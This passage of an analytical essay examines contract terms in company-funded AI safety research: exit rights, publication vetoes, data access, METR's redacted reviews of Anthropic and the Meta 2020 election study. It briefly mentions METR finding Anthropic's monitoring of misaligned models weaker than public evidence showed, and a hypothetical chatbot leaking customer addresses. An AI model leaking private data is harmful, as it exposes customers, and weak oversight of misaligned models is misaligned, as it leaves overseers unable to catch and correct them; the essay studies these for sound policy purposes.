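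Facebook's reported right was also much cruder than Lerner and Malmendier's option contract. The published accounts mention no fee for stopping, so nothing in the reported terms discouraged Facebook from using the right opportunistically. The institute had no single agreed project, so it would have been hard to say what counted as departing from one.

The institute survived the controversy and later became part of TUM's School of Social Sciences and Technology, which the university founded in 2021. The disclosures don't show that Facebook changed or blocked any of the institute's research, but they illustrate how hard it is to assess a promise of academic freedom without knowing the payment terms.

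A sponsor can also threaten to withdraw money over something unrelated to the research. According to an unnamed source cited by Columbia Journalism Review, a European Union expert group that was considering competition policy heard that Facebook would stop supporting academic and journalistic projects if the group pursued the idea. One anonymous source is weak evidence that this happened, but a right to stop for any reason would let a sponsor withdraw funding this way, even from academics who had nothing to do with the dispute.

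### Ways to limit the right

The partners can choose a compromise between a right to stop at any moment and a promise to pay whatever happens. The simplest is a notice period. Under the reported terms of Facebook's funding for the Munich institute, $6 million of the $7.5 million was at risk after the first payment. If Facebook had been required to give 12 months' notice, the institute would have been sure of roughly another $1.5 million whenever Facebook decided to leave, and would have had time to finish short projects and look for another sponsor.

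A year's notice doesn't protect a doctoral student. Students at the Imperial laboratory, for example, have 42 months of funding. If the company gave a year's notice after a student's first 12 months, her money would run out 18 months early. The company could instead pay the university the full cost of each student when she starts. It could still decline to fund new students, which would let it leave gradually without ending anyone's funding partway through a degree.

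Lütge argued that spending Facebook's money on temporary doctoral and postdoctoral posts, instead of permanent professorships, reduced the pressure to win more of it. This is persuasive if the university already holds enough money to cover those posts. But if the payments arrive year by year, temporary staff are the most likely to lose their jobs if Facebook stops paying, because the university has no obligation to keep them.

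Paying in advance gives academics the most freedom, but it also removes the company's main protection if they neglect the project. A company could reasonably pay in advance for a group it knows well, or for work the academics would want to do anyway. With an unfamiliar group, it could start with a six-month pilot and pay for the rest in advance if the pilot goes well.

The timing of the decision matters as much as the amount. In the leak test, the company could be free to leave until both sides agree on the final design, and then be bound to pay until the professor publishes the results. When it became bound, it would know whether she had taken the preparation seriously, but not whether the chatbot had failed. A court could confirm both dates. This arrangement suits a single planned test better than open-ended research, where an embarrassing result may turn up in the first week.

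For open-ended research, the partners could combine an exit fee with an outside assessor. A company that left early would pay the cost of finishing the work, unless the assessor found that the academics had abandoned the agreed project. A single fee can't both punish researchers who drift and protect honest ones, but an expert in the field can tell them apart where a court can't. This works only if both sides trust the assessor, and the cost would be hard to justify for a $50,000 grant. A joint body could replace the assessor if the company's members had no veto.

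A company may also have a good reason to halt an experiment immediately, for example if the leak test starts to expose real customers' details. It doesn't need a right to end the partnership to do this. The contract could let either side pause an experiment for a fixed number of days while the company fixes the problem, and require the company to keep paying salaries and stipends during the pause.

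## Who decides what is published, and when?

Suppose the company funds the leak test to the end, and the professor finds that the chatbot reveals a real customer's address in 4% of test conversations. The company's contract may still let it delay the paper, cut parts of it or block it entirely. Academics join partnerships largely to publish, so these clauses affect both how hard they work and what everyone else learns.

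### What the usual clauses allow

| Clause | What the company may do | Possible effect on the leak test |
|---|---|---|
| Publication review | Read the manuscript for a fixed period before release and ask for deletions or delay | The company learns about the leak before its customers do and can start a repair |
| Deletion of confidential material | Remove its own secrets from the text | Real addresses come out, and so may the 4% if the contract defines "confidential" loosely |
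| Patent delay | Hold the paper back while lawyers apply for a patent, since early publication can destroy the right to one | The paper waits if the test contains an invention |
| Approval of the text | Refuse permission to publish, or give it only for wording the company accepts | "In 4% of conversations" becomes "in rare cases", or nothing appears |
| Ownership of results | Decide who may use or release the data, code and models | The professor can describe the test but can't give it to anyone who wants to repeat it |

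Review and approval clauses differ most when the company doesn't respond. Under a review clause, the academics may publish once the review period ends. Under an approval clause, they have to wait for an answer, so the company can block a paper by not replying. Ownership terms can have the same effect less visibly, because academics who don't own their results may need permission to publish them.

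### Why a company might give up its veto

Pereira suggests that x, the project type in the running example, can also measure how open the results are. At x = 1, anyone can use the new knowledge. At lower values, the company can keep more of it private, which makes it more valuable commercially and less attractive to the academics.

The earlier calculations then apply to secrecy as well as to topics. If only the academics' effort is hidden, a joint body would choose about x = 0.78 and leave most of the results open, while a company in charge would keep them secret. A right to publish is therefore partly a way to reward effort that the contract can't require. But one scale can't describe every project, since the leak test is highly applied research and the professor could still publish all of it.

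In the running example, a veto would also make the company's favourite project less likely to succeed. A success there is worth 1 to the company and 0.6 to the academics, whose hidden effort is 0.3. Suppose that one success in four would embarrass the company, that the company can block the paper in those cases, and that a blocked paper is worth nothing to the academics. A success is then worth only 0.45 to them on average, so their effort falls to 0.225 and the probability of success falls from 0.55 to about 0.51.

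The company loses about 0.038 through the missing successes, but it avoids the damage that embarrassing papers would have done. If each such paper would cost it D, the veto is worth having only if

D > (1 − k)²·VU·VF/(cu·p)

where p is the probability of success without a veto. In the example the limit is about 0.27. It doesn't depend on how often embarrassing results turn up, because the lost effort and the avoided damage both rise in proportion.

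The veto also leaves the academics about 0.08 worse off. It benefits the two partners combined only if each embarrassing paper would do at least about 0.85 of damage, which is nearly as much as a success is worth to the company. If the damage is between 0.27 and 0.85, the company will want a veto even though it leaves the partnership worse off overall. This calculation excludes the effect on the customers, who would presumably want to know about the leak.

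Delay does much less harm than a veto. If a 30-day review reduced a paper's value by 2%, the academics' effort would fall only from 0.3 to 0.294. A wait of several months could be worse in AI than in slower fields, because another group may publish first or the company may replace the model. If that wait reduced the paper's value by 20%, effort would fall to 0.24.

The example probably exaggerates the harm from a veto when the academics mainly want the leak repaired. They would still gain something if the company blocked their paper but repaired the leak.

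Companies also have to decide whether to let their own scientists publish. Pereira suggests that letting them continue to publish can motivate them, and cites Cockburn and Henderson, who found that firms that rewarded researchers for their standing among other scientists were more productive than their rivals. This is only an association, and successful firms may find it easier to offer such rewards. Pereira also notes conflicting findings on whether worries about who will own the results keep companies and universities from working together at all.

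### A template based on what the data has touched

The long negotiation over the online marketplace's bargaining transcripts eventually produced an agreement, which Bergemann and colleagues turned into a template called PBOS ("Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science"). The template sorts everything a project produces by whether the company's private data has influenced its content.

| Subject | What the template provides |
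|---|---|
| Methods | Architectures (the designs of models), training code, benchmarks, equations and figures free of company data belong to the university, which commits to releasing the code, designs and benchmarks with the paper |
| Models without company data | The university may also publish untrained models and models trained only on public or simulated data |
| Models trained on company data | The weights belong to the company, whoever designed the model |
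| Research licence | The academics may use those weights to run evaluations and publish findings, but not to distribute, deploy or sell the model |
| Licence for the company | The company may use the university's released work for any purpose, free of charge |
| Review | The company has 30 days to check that no private information has slipped into a figure or table |
| Patent delay | The company may ask for up to 90 days if the work contains something patentable |

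The rule treats trained models differently from untrained designs because only trained weights can reveal training data. Someone with a copy of a trained model may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, or even reconstruct parts of it. The rule also covers fine-tuning, in which a team trains a public model further on private data. The company owns the resulting weights, while the original weights stay open.

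The partners can check much of this because training takes place on the company's machines and transfer logs record what leaves them. The contract must also list what counts as "The Science" rather than refer vaguely to academic purposes, and the company may not later object that anything on the list is confidential. Bergemann and colleagues argue that scientists have to help write this list, because a lawyer can't easily tell whether a diagram was derived from the data.

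Bergemann and colleagues take their precedents from inside companies. DeepMind described AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, in *Nature* in 2016 but did not release the weights, and OpenAI did the same with its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Their conclusion that the science alone gives a company no competitive advantage goes too far. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the architecture, citing competition and safety. A company that thinks its training methods are its main advantage would probably refuse the template's first clause.

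The template is also based on a single agreement, and one of its three proponents, Mekel-Bobrov, works for eBay. The proponents conjecture that it will lead to more collaborations. If the patent delay began only after the review ended, a paper could wait about four months, which is short compared with the months the lawyers spent on the original contract.

### Applying the template to a safety finding

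The template was a solution to a dispute over a valuable file of model weights. In the leak test, nobody wants to publish the chatbot's weights. The company is worried about the 4% result, and the template is less clear about results than about weights.

The research licence lets the academics publish findings. But the rule against suppressing a paper protects "The Science", which Bergemann and colleagues define as equations, architectures, descriptions of algorithms and figures that contain no company data. That list doesn't include the failure rate of a model trained on private data, and a company lawyer could argue that the rate reveals something about that data. The academics could reasonably reply that the licence would be pointless if they couldn't report what they measured, but they would be having this argument after the company had seen the result.

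The partners could avoid this by adding findings to the list. The contract might guarantee the academics the right to publish how often a model failed, under what conditions and how serious the failures were. This is easy to negotiate while nobody knows the results, and the academics would learn something from the company's reaction.

Evidence that the chatbot leaks customer data is harder to handle. The most convincing proof would be a transcript in which it gives out a customer's address, and the company should certainly be able to delete the address. One solution is to plant some invented customers in the training data. If the chatbot gives out one of their addresses, the professor can publish the whole conversation.

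Interpretability research fits the template worst. Suppose the academics find a pattern of activity inside the model that appears whenever the model is about to reveal private information. The pattern is a list of numbers taken from weights trained on the company's data, so under the template's test it would seem to belong to the company. Other researchers would need those numbers to check the finding, so the partners would have to either make an exception for the numbers or repeat the experiment on a model trained on public data.

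The agreement for a safety partnership should also state how long the research licence lasts. If the licence ends with the agreement, a company that is allowed to leave early can prevent the academics from running the extra tests that a journal's reviewers ask for.

### How often companies hold such rights

Clinical trials provide the best numbers on publication rights, because ethics committees keep the trial plans, called protocols. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement. Six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved these protocols between 2000 and 2003.

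Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86%), the company could at least review any paper, and in some it could forbid publication. Only 39 (9%) put no constraint on the academics, and the other 24 referred to separate documents. The company had a right to review or disapprove papers in 92% of the agreements when it was formally responsible for the trial, but in only 26% when the academics were responsible and the company just helped, for example by providing free drugs.

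Kasenda and colleagues had to put review and disapproval rights in one category because the wording was often ambiguous. This is unfortunate, since a right to comment and a right to forbid have very different effects. The ambiguity also matters in itself, because an academic who can't tell which right her sponsor holds may act as if it were the stronger one. Gøtzsche and colleagues, in an earlier Danish study of 88 protocols that Kasenda and colleagues cite, judged that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

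Readers of the published articles rarely learned about these agreements. Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements for 268 trials that academics published, and 197 of the articles (74%) didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, but in 18 of those cases the protocol gave the company a right to review or disapprove.

How the companies used their rights is harder to tell. Researchers published 61% of the trials in which the company could constrain publication, compared with 72% of those without constraints. The second group contains only 39 trials, so the difference could easily be chance, and the trials differed in other ways too. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the investigators whether a sponsor had ever changed or stopped a paper. Companies can also influence papers without such rights. Two-thirds of all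 the published articles the team found had a company employee as an author, as did 14 of the 37 that claimed unrestricted rights.

In *Delay and Secrecy* (2011), later published in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole come closer to measuring the consequences. Among academic researchers in Germany, a 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's sponsorship raised the probability of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points, with other factors held constant.

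That is a substantial effect, but it groups three-month patent delays with results that are never published. It is also unclear whether company funding causes the secrecy. Researchers whose work has obvious commercial value are likely to attract more of that funding, and they might keep more of their work secret even without it.

The percentages from medicine shouldn't be applied to AI. The company sponsoring a drug trial typically designs the study and hires academics to find and treat the patients, whereas in a safety partnership the academics often bring the method. The protocols are also more than 20 years old, and journals have since become stricter. But two observations probably do apply to AI. The partner formally in charge tends to hold the publication rights, which gives academics another reason to prefer a joint body. Readers also can't reliably infer the terms of an agreement from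 the published paper.

AI may be worse in this second respect. A safety study that involves no human subjects usually needs no ethics approval, so no committee has a file to consult later. The partners' announcements may also leave out the publication terms, as they did at Michigan and Imperial.

Universities can refuse bad terms. Kasenda and colleagues cite a survey by Mello and colleagues in which about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they wouldn't let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. These stated policies are hard to reconcile with the protocols from Europe and Canada, though a protocol that only lets the sponsor review a paper would comply with them.

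### Dangerous details and embarrassing facts

Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold a safety result, which makes bad reasons harder to recognise. The professor's paper on the chatbot might contain three things the company wants to remove:

- The failure rate of 4%, which is embarrassing.
- The exact wording that makes the chatbot give out an address, which anyone could copy until the company repairs it.
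- A description of how the company filters its training data, which competitors would like to read.

The paper should report how often the chatbot fails, because the public has an interest in that rate and it gives attackers little help. The researchers should withhold the wording of the prompts that cause the failures until the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes, whichever comes first, as security researchers commonly do with flaws in ordinary software. The paper can usually omit the description of the filter, unless readers need it to understand why the chatbot fails.

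The company can easily present the first item as the second. It might say, for example, that publishing the rate would encourage people to look for the wording, and this might be true. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over Meta's internal research. Four employees gave the US Congress documents and alleged that the company had hidden safety risks to children, partly by deleting evidence. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That is a good reason to delete data, but an outsider who can't see the data can't tell whether it was the real one.

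The company shouldn't make the final decision on publication, but the academics aren't neutral either. They want to publish, and a paper that includes working attacks will probably attract more attention. They may also know less than the company about how hard an attack would be in practice.

A third person, chosen by both sides before the work began, could decide. She might be an expert at another university or at a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and she would sign a confidentiality agreement so that she could read everything. The company would have to justify each deletion separately. In medicine, Kasenda and colleagues similarly consider a general reference to confidentiality insufficient and accept a pending patent only as a reason for a limited delay. If the expert hadn't ruled by the end of the review period, the academics could publish everything except the disputed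 details.

The default determines which side gains from delay. The company has no reason to answer the expert's questions quickly if the paper is held until she decides, and the academics have no reason to if the full text is published automatically.

Some details should stay secret for longer than any ordinary deadline. A method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon doesn't become safe to publish after 90 days, and it may work on other companies' models after the sponsor has fixed its own. In that case the sponsor isn't the only party to consult, and may not be the right one. The expert could give the details to the other developers in confidence while the academics published only that such a weakness existed. A government body is probably better placed to contact those developers than a professor, since rival companies have more reason to respond to it.

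A university could spread the cost by appointing one such expert for all its AI agreements, much as it has an ethics committee for studies of human subjects.

### What happened when Anthropic could redact an outside review

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, evaluates AI models and has worked with several of the companies that make them. Its dealings with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show unusually clearly what happens when a company decides how much of an outsider's evidence the public may see, although METR isn't a university and its staff don't depend on journal articles for their careers.

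Redactions can be minor. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR researcher, listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

METR could also disagree in public. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. METR had seen non-public material, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. By May, METR (2026) had also reviewed a set of planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

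Withheld evidence mattered more in October, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR added in its review that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only Anthropic's version would therefore have got too favourable an impression, whatever Anthropic's reasons for withholding the examples.

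In the November case, METR spent about 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, and the agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything in it. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

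METR kept the right to describe its level of access, to state that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did all three. Readers learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that some of the most important support for METR's conclusions about risk was missing.

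The report included an estimate from test scores, which had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR also reported no sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and the public could check it less well than the estimate because Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

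Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. This is a safety reason if one thinks AI is advancing too fast, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown that September. But a company protecting trade secrets could give the same reason, and Anthropic gave it in the month it planned to sell shares to the public. Both motives could be real, and both would lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell them apart from the public version. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic compare the two versions.

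METR's three rights would be a useful minimum in a university's contract, because a company could remove evidence but couldn't hide that it had done so. They aren't enough for academic research, because a journal's reviewers can't assess a conclusion whose main evidence is missing, and other scientists can't build on it. A professor who expected to publish such a paper would have little reason to put her best work into it, for the reasons in Pereira's model.

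METR's independence has limits as well. According to its home page, it doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it relies on them for access to their models, which they let it use for free.

### Disclosing company ties

Academics in AI often don't have to be that open. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. It counted a conflict of interest whenever at least one author listed a company affiliation, which was the case for 27.65% of the papers. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was more than a third in 2024.

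The share was highest at the most prestigious venues. It was 35% at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, two of the field's main conferences, compared with 18% at workshops. This may be because companies do better research, or because the conferences favour the kind of research that companies do. We can't tell which from the counts.

An affiliation is a strange measure of a conflict of interest because it is the one tie every reader can already see. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that a tie doesn't mean anyone acted badly. Their method can't detect a company tie when a professor lists only her university on a paper, even if the company paid for the students, provided the model and read the draft. The true share of papers with company ties must therefore be higher than 27.65%, but nobody can say by how much.

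They propose requiring a statement, or even a checkbox, when authors submit a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these conferences, didn't require one, although journals routinely require such declarations from the same researchers.

A disclosure requirement alone may not be enough. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who studied research on social media and other technology, found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships. In a large database of publications, they found only 472 by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is rough because it compares a count of people with a count of papers, and some grants may not have led to a publication. But they also found several papers that reported company funding and still declared no competing interests. They attribute this mostly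 to habit, and think researchers tend to see their own ties as irrelevant.

Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry funding. Some of the gap may arise because companies choose questions they expect to turn out well for them, or scientists who already agree with them. In either case, readers would want to know about the funding.

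Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose several measures:

- Journals should ask authors, reviewers and editors about company ties more than once, and say plainly that past funding and special access to data count.
- Journals should audit papers they have already published for undisclosed ties.
- Authors who fail to disclose could face compulsory retraction, and reviewers could lose their role.
- Journals should share a database of conflicts of interest, partly to prevent honest mistakes.
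- Reviewers should ask whether the company had a "first look" at the results and could have changed or abandoned the study because of them.

The last of these is the most useful for safety research, because it concerns what a company could do and not only what it paid. Registered reports, a popular safeguard, don't remove the problem. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the outcome whatever it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company holding the data can run the analysis privately first, then decide whether to invite academics to register it. The safeguard should work better for the leak test, because the professor designs the test herself and the company can't easily know the answer until she has run it. The company could still try a similar test beforehand.

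A researcher can disclose the company's role in her paper in about four sentences. They should list the funding and model access she received, state whether the company could review or approve the text, and report whether it asked for deletions and what kind. Before signing a contract with the company, she should check whether it forbids her to mention the contract.

Compulsory retraction seems too severe for safety findings. If the professor forgot to declare a small consulting fee from two years earlier, her test would still work and the chatbot would still leak addresses, but a company that disliked the paper could get it withdrawn by reporting her. A prominent correction would tell readers about the fee without removing the warning about the leak.

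## What changes when the company controls the models and the data?

Even with an unrestricted right to publish the leak test, the professor may have nothing worth publishing if the company gives her an unrepresentative copy of the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot leaks addresses only when it can read a customer's account history. It can read the history in a fifth of conversations and leaks an address in a fifth of those, so the overall leak rate is 4%. If her test copy can't read account histories, she will find no leaks however many conversations she tries, and her results will look the same as those from a chatbot that never leaks addresses.

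A university knows how much money it has received and can look for another donor if the payments stop, but only the company can provide its own models and records. The company can provide only some of them, withdraw them later, or answer every question truthfully without mentioning anything the academics didn't think to ask about. In Pereira's terms, model credits are verifiable effort, while candour about the model is hidden effort.

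Like a publication veto, the risk of losing access can discourage academics, because they may do most of the work and then be unable to finish the paper.

Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that this dependence sets social media apart from older industries. Scientists can test a food or a drug without the manufacturer's help, but only the platforms control their data. AI models fall in between. Anyone can pay to question a public chatbot, much as anyone can buy and analyse a soft drink, but customers can't see the training data or the company's earlier tests.

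### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the academics receive | What they can study | What they still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same chatbot or API as other customers, perhaps with free credits | How often the model fails on questions they write | Hidden instructions and filters, and some changes to the model |
| Special permissions | Early access, higher usage limits or fewer filters | What the model would do without its filters, or before its release | The training data and the results of the company's own tests |
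| Model weights | A copy of the model, or supervised use of one | What happens inside the model, and how further training changes it | How customers use the model |
| Internal data | Training data, usage records or earlier test results | Why the model fails, and how often it does so in real use | Any records the company left out |
| Staff help | Engineers who answer questions | What the data mean, and which experiments are possible | Anything the engineers don't mention |

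These kinds of access don't always come in this order. Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets any academic download a copy that the company can't take back but doesn't include help from its engineers. For the leak test, usage records would probably be more useful than weights, because they would show what real customers ask.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

The most closely observed partnership of this kind was in social media. In 2020, researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University about a joint study, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an account by CSMaP, Tucker's own research centre. The partners wanted to know how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes during that year's US election.

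Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, and Meta had no veto over the choice. The team ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. One group saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of Facebook's algorithmic order. Another saw no reshared posts, a third saw fewer posts from people who shared their politics, and a fourth deactivated their accounts for six weeks.

Meta paid for the study behind Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, but the academics accepted no money from the company, including for student assistants. The paper's supplement describes how the partners divided the decisions. A few academics served as the "core authors" of each paper and had the final say over the analysis plan and the text if the team disagreed. Meta checked the proposed studies for legal, privacy and feasibility problems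 before anyone analysed the data. Before publication, it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information, and it requested none for this paper.

Even so, Meta's control of the data limited what the core authors could write. In their plan for the advertising paper, they promised to report how many minutes a day people spent on each platform. Meta considered those figures commercially sensitive and released only each user's time relative to the average. This was a small loss, but authors with the final say over the text still can't report figures that the company withholds.

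The academics also had less access to data because they refused to take pay. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which allows them to see the raw data. These academics didn't, so they relied on Meta's researchers to write the code that turned raw data into tables. The academics reviewed and approved the code, watched some analyses through screen sharing, and repeated others on data without names or other identifying details.

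The timing of access matters, as one mistake shows. The team matched Instagram users with the wrong information about the advertisements they had seen. By the time anyone noticed, the project had cut the links between accounts and study records to protect privacy, so Allcott and colleagues could correct the data for only 13% of the Instagram participants. The error affected some descriptive tables but not the experimental results.

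### What the observer saw

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent observer, or rapporteur. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about the work in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He had spent more than 500 hours observing some 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings. He also conducted 41 interviews with the two research teams, spoke to other Meta employees and outside experts, and could read emails, drafts and journal reviews.

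Wagner set four conditions for truly independent research on social media. The last column summarises the answers Wagner gave Hendrix.

| Condition | Met? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The study doesn't depend entirely on the company for funding | No | Meta paid the research costs, although the academics took no money |
| Researchers have the raw data | No | They could check code and some results, but didn't have individual users' data on their own computers |
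| Researchers can learn from inside sources how the platform works | Partly | They learned a great deal, but may not have heard about everything that was possible |
| Researchers can guide the order of the work | Partly | Both sides agreed on the order, but Meta steered the discussion |

The evidence on candour is the most useful for AI safety because a contract couldn't easily have required candour. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer other information. The possible evidence of this reluctance concerned access to data. Wagner saw no such reluctance on research methods, where Meta's staff were eager to make suggestions.

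The academics leading one paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them said it would have been nice to have those data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic objected that Meta had told them no, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner, who had attended hundreds of meetings, couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other, so a court would have little chance of finding out.

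Meta also ruled out some questions. Several academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only changes based on existing ones. This is hard to reconcile with Facebook's promise, when it announced the study in 2020, not to restrict the academics' questions.

### The order of the papers and Meta's account of them

Facebook had expected the first papers no earlier than mid-2021. The first four appeared on 27 July 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023, updated 2025) lists them as three experiments and one study of how liberals and conservatives saw different news. The deactivation experiment followed in May 2024 and a study of how misinformation spread in December 2024. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) released another paper in May 2025, four and a half years after the election.

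The early experiments changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects, and had recommended finishing them first. There were also good scientific reasons for this order, because the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to interest leading journals. But the academics could have started with a broad description of political information on Facebook, a paper that its lead author needed for a tenure decision.

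The order mattered because the first results got the most attention. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. He also said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

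Wagner thought that Clegg's claims about polarisation went beyond the evidence, and few serious researchers had blamed social media alone in the first place. According to CJR, some of the project's researchers also disagreed strongly with Clegg. The academics persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers. They had hired their own publicity firm and refused to meet Meta's. A company that can't change a paper can still reach more people with its own summary, so a contract should at least let the academics publish first and answer that summary freely.

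Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend the partnership as a model, calling it "independence by permission". The academics refused pay, which would be hard to copy because many researchers, especially those outside rich universities, can't afford to work for years without support.

In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the academics, said that the alternative to such a partnership was to wait for the law to change or not do the research. Both views seem right, because the academics learned things they couldn't have learned alone, but Meta decided what they could learn.

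### Changes during the experiment

The experiment with the chronological feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during this period to limit false claims about the election. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes in the published study, even though they compared the chronological feed with the normal one.

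Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall, the normal feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content without them. The gap would have been about 22% if the changes were in force throughout the experiment, and about 32% if they applied only from election day. These are rough estimates, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

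Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the researchers stood by their study and noted that they had warned against simple conclusions. Newspapers had reported in October 2020 that "break glass" measures existed, but the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of them. A leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, describes only 12 of the 63 measures.

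The academics had preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before they saw the results. This prevented them from quietly changing the analysis but did not require Meta to record changes to the platform. An AI company could spoil the leak test in the same way, without bad intent, by updating the chatbot halfway through.

The critics also needed Meta's data. Bagchi and colleagues worked without the company's involvement or review, but they relied on a dataset that Meta hadn't updated since 2022. According to Jackson, Meta had no similar partnership for the 2024 election and had made its platforms harder for academics to study.

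### Munger's criticism

Better access wouldn't have solved every problem with the study. The political scientist Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, called the experiments beautiful but doubted that anyone could apply their results elsewhere. Nobody can repeat the 2020 election, and Facebook and Instagram have changed since then. Princeton DSS, a university data service, says other researchers can apply to use the project's restricted data in a secure system. This lets them check the calculations, but not whether the same experiment would give the same result today.

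Munger also thinks the study's strict statistical rules hid an important result. In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook reduced a measure of voting for Donald Trump by 0.026. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large 1.5% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested, the figure rose to 7.6%, above their limit of 5%. They wrote that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, but under their rule they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

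Munger suggests in *The Incoherence of Science Reform* that this happened because about three dozen researchers were working together. Each probably had a favourite outcome to add, and every added outcome made the statistical test stricter for all the outcomes. The adjustment protects readers from false alarms, so the better solution is probably to name one or two main outcomes in advance. For the leak test, these could be how often the chatbot reveals an address and how often it reveals payment details.

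*What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (Munger, 2024) concludes that governments should regulate social media without waiting for such studies to settle its effects. Outdated results are an even worse problem in AI, because companies now replace their models within months. A finding about one model's failure rate may be obsolete before a journal publishes it, though a general testing method can remain useful.

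A law could reduce the company's discretion over data access. Heiss and Freiling describe the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. Early studies found that platforms interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons. In *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) expect platforms to comply only partly unless they also face public pressure and strong oversight. Researchers with a legal right to data would also still depend on the company's engineers to volunteer what they know.

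### Credits, fellowships and terms of use at AI companies

Model credits are the simplest form of access that AI companies offer. Anthropic has given them to researchers at the Australian National University, and OpenAI has given them to researchers at Michigan. Credits work well for studying how a public model behaves, because academics can choose their own questions and don't have to tell the company what they find. They are much less useful for interpretability research, which usually requires access to the model's weights.

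Credits can also influence what researchers study. A group with free use of one company's model will tend to study that model and prefer questions it can answer through the public interface. When the company retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, announced in 2026, offers outside researchers a stipend, mentoring and computing support, but no access to the company's internal systems. A good mentor can save a fellow months by explaining which experiments are likely to fail. But the fellow can't check what the mentor leaves out, and may hesitate to press for details if she hopes for a job at the company.

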